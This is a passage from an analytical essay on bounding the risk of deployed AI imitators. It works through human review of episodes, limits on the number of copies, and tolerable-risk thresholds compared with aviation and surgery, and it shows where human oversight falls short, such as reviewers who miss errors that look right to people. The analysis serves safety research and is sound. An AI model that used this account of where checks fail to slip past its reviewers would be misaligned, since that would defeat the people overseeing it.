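An operator can end each episode early and have a person check the result before it takes effect. For a harm that can happen only once, any reduction in total risk comes from the check, because the imitator still writes the same number of tokens when the same work is divided into shorter episodes. If reviewers miss a share m of the harmful outputs, the extra risk is at most m·T·e. Reviewers who miss 1% would raise the allowed e for the grave harm from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³. If the imitator's e were one in a million, reviewers could miss at most one harmful output in a billion.

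People are not that reliable, as the assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin showed. They may also make the same mistakes as the imitator, since a model that learned from people will tend to make mistakes that look right to people. At one minute per episode and 2,000 working hours a year, the running example would need about 8,300 full-time reviewers. If models wrote 1% of the tokens that Google processed in May 2026, checking that output at the same pace would take about 3.2 million people. Checking only consequential actions would take far fewer, for the same reasons that such actions are easier to test.

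Limiting the number of copies helps with an absolute guarantee, but only in proportion, so halving the number of copies allows each one twice the error. If an imitator has an e of one in a million, the operator would have to cut the deployment to 10,000 tokens a year, or ten episodes, to stay within the guaranteed 0.01 extra harms a year. A limit on copies doesn't help with a relative guarantee, and if one company's limit sends its customers to a competitor's model, the total harm may not fall.

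Limits are more useful against harms that require many copies to fail together. If a grid collapses only when 100 stations shut down, a model that controls at most 50 of them can't cause a collapse through its failures alone. Two different models can still fail on the same day, so the limit works best if operators keep some stations under human control.

Limiting the number of copies also makes evidence accumulate more slowly. According to a study that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults in some large software systems each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A single copy would almost never reveal such a fault, while 100,000 copies running continuously would encounter it about 20 times a year. An operator who releases a version gradually should therefore add copies only as fast as the record of harmless operation grows.

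### How much risk to tolerate

The remaining option is to promise less by raising the tolerable-risk threshold, which is the rate of harm that a regulator or operator agrees to accept. The allowed error rises in proportion to this threshold. In the running example, accepting one extra grave harm a year instead of 0.01 would raise the allowed e from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹². Accepting 1,000 a year, each with many deaths, would raise it only to 10⁻⁹. No threshold that people would plausibly accept makes the additive bound easy to meet.

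A threshold's unit matters as much as its size. Civil aviation often requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because it gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. For 100,000 AI copies running around the clock, the same rate would allow nearly one catastrophe a year, because together they would accumulate 880 million hours annually.

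To match the risk of the aircraft fleet, these copies would need a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹² per hour, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ per token if each wrote 50 tokens a second. If a threshold for AI is stated per hour or per conversation, the total harm it allows grows with every copy. The threshold should therefore limit the harm from a whole deployment, or from all deployments together.

Human performance can also serve as the threshold. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If surgeons cause a certain injury in one operation out of 1,000, then 1,500 operations without the injury would support a claim that the robot causes it at most twice as often. This claim is testable because surgeons cause the injury fairly often. A threshold set at the human rate is hardest to verify for harms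 that people almost never cause.

Some safety engineers require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means a developer must adopt any further protection unless the effort and expense are out of proportion to the benefit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that a system meets this requirement. He finds that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand it, and developers who only follow standards may miss chances to reduce risk.

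For an imitator, this would mean measuring the rate of the minor harm, which takes 1.5 million episodes, without waiting for a method that also works for the grave one. The approach's weakness is that the lowest practicable risk may still be unacceptable. A developer could adopt every practicable protection against the grave harm and still have no evidence that its rate is below one in a billion episodes, the rate that would produce one grave harm a year in the running example.
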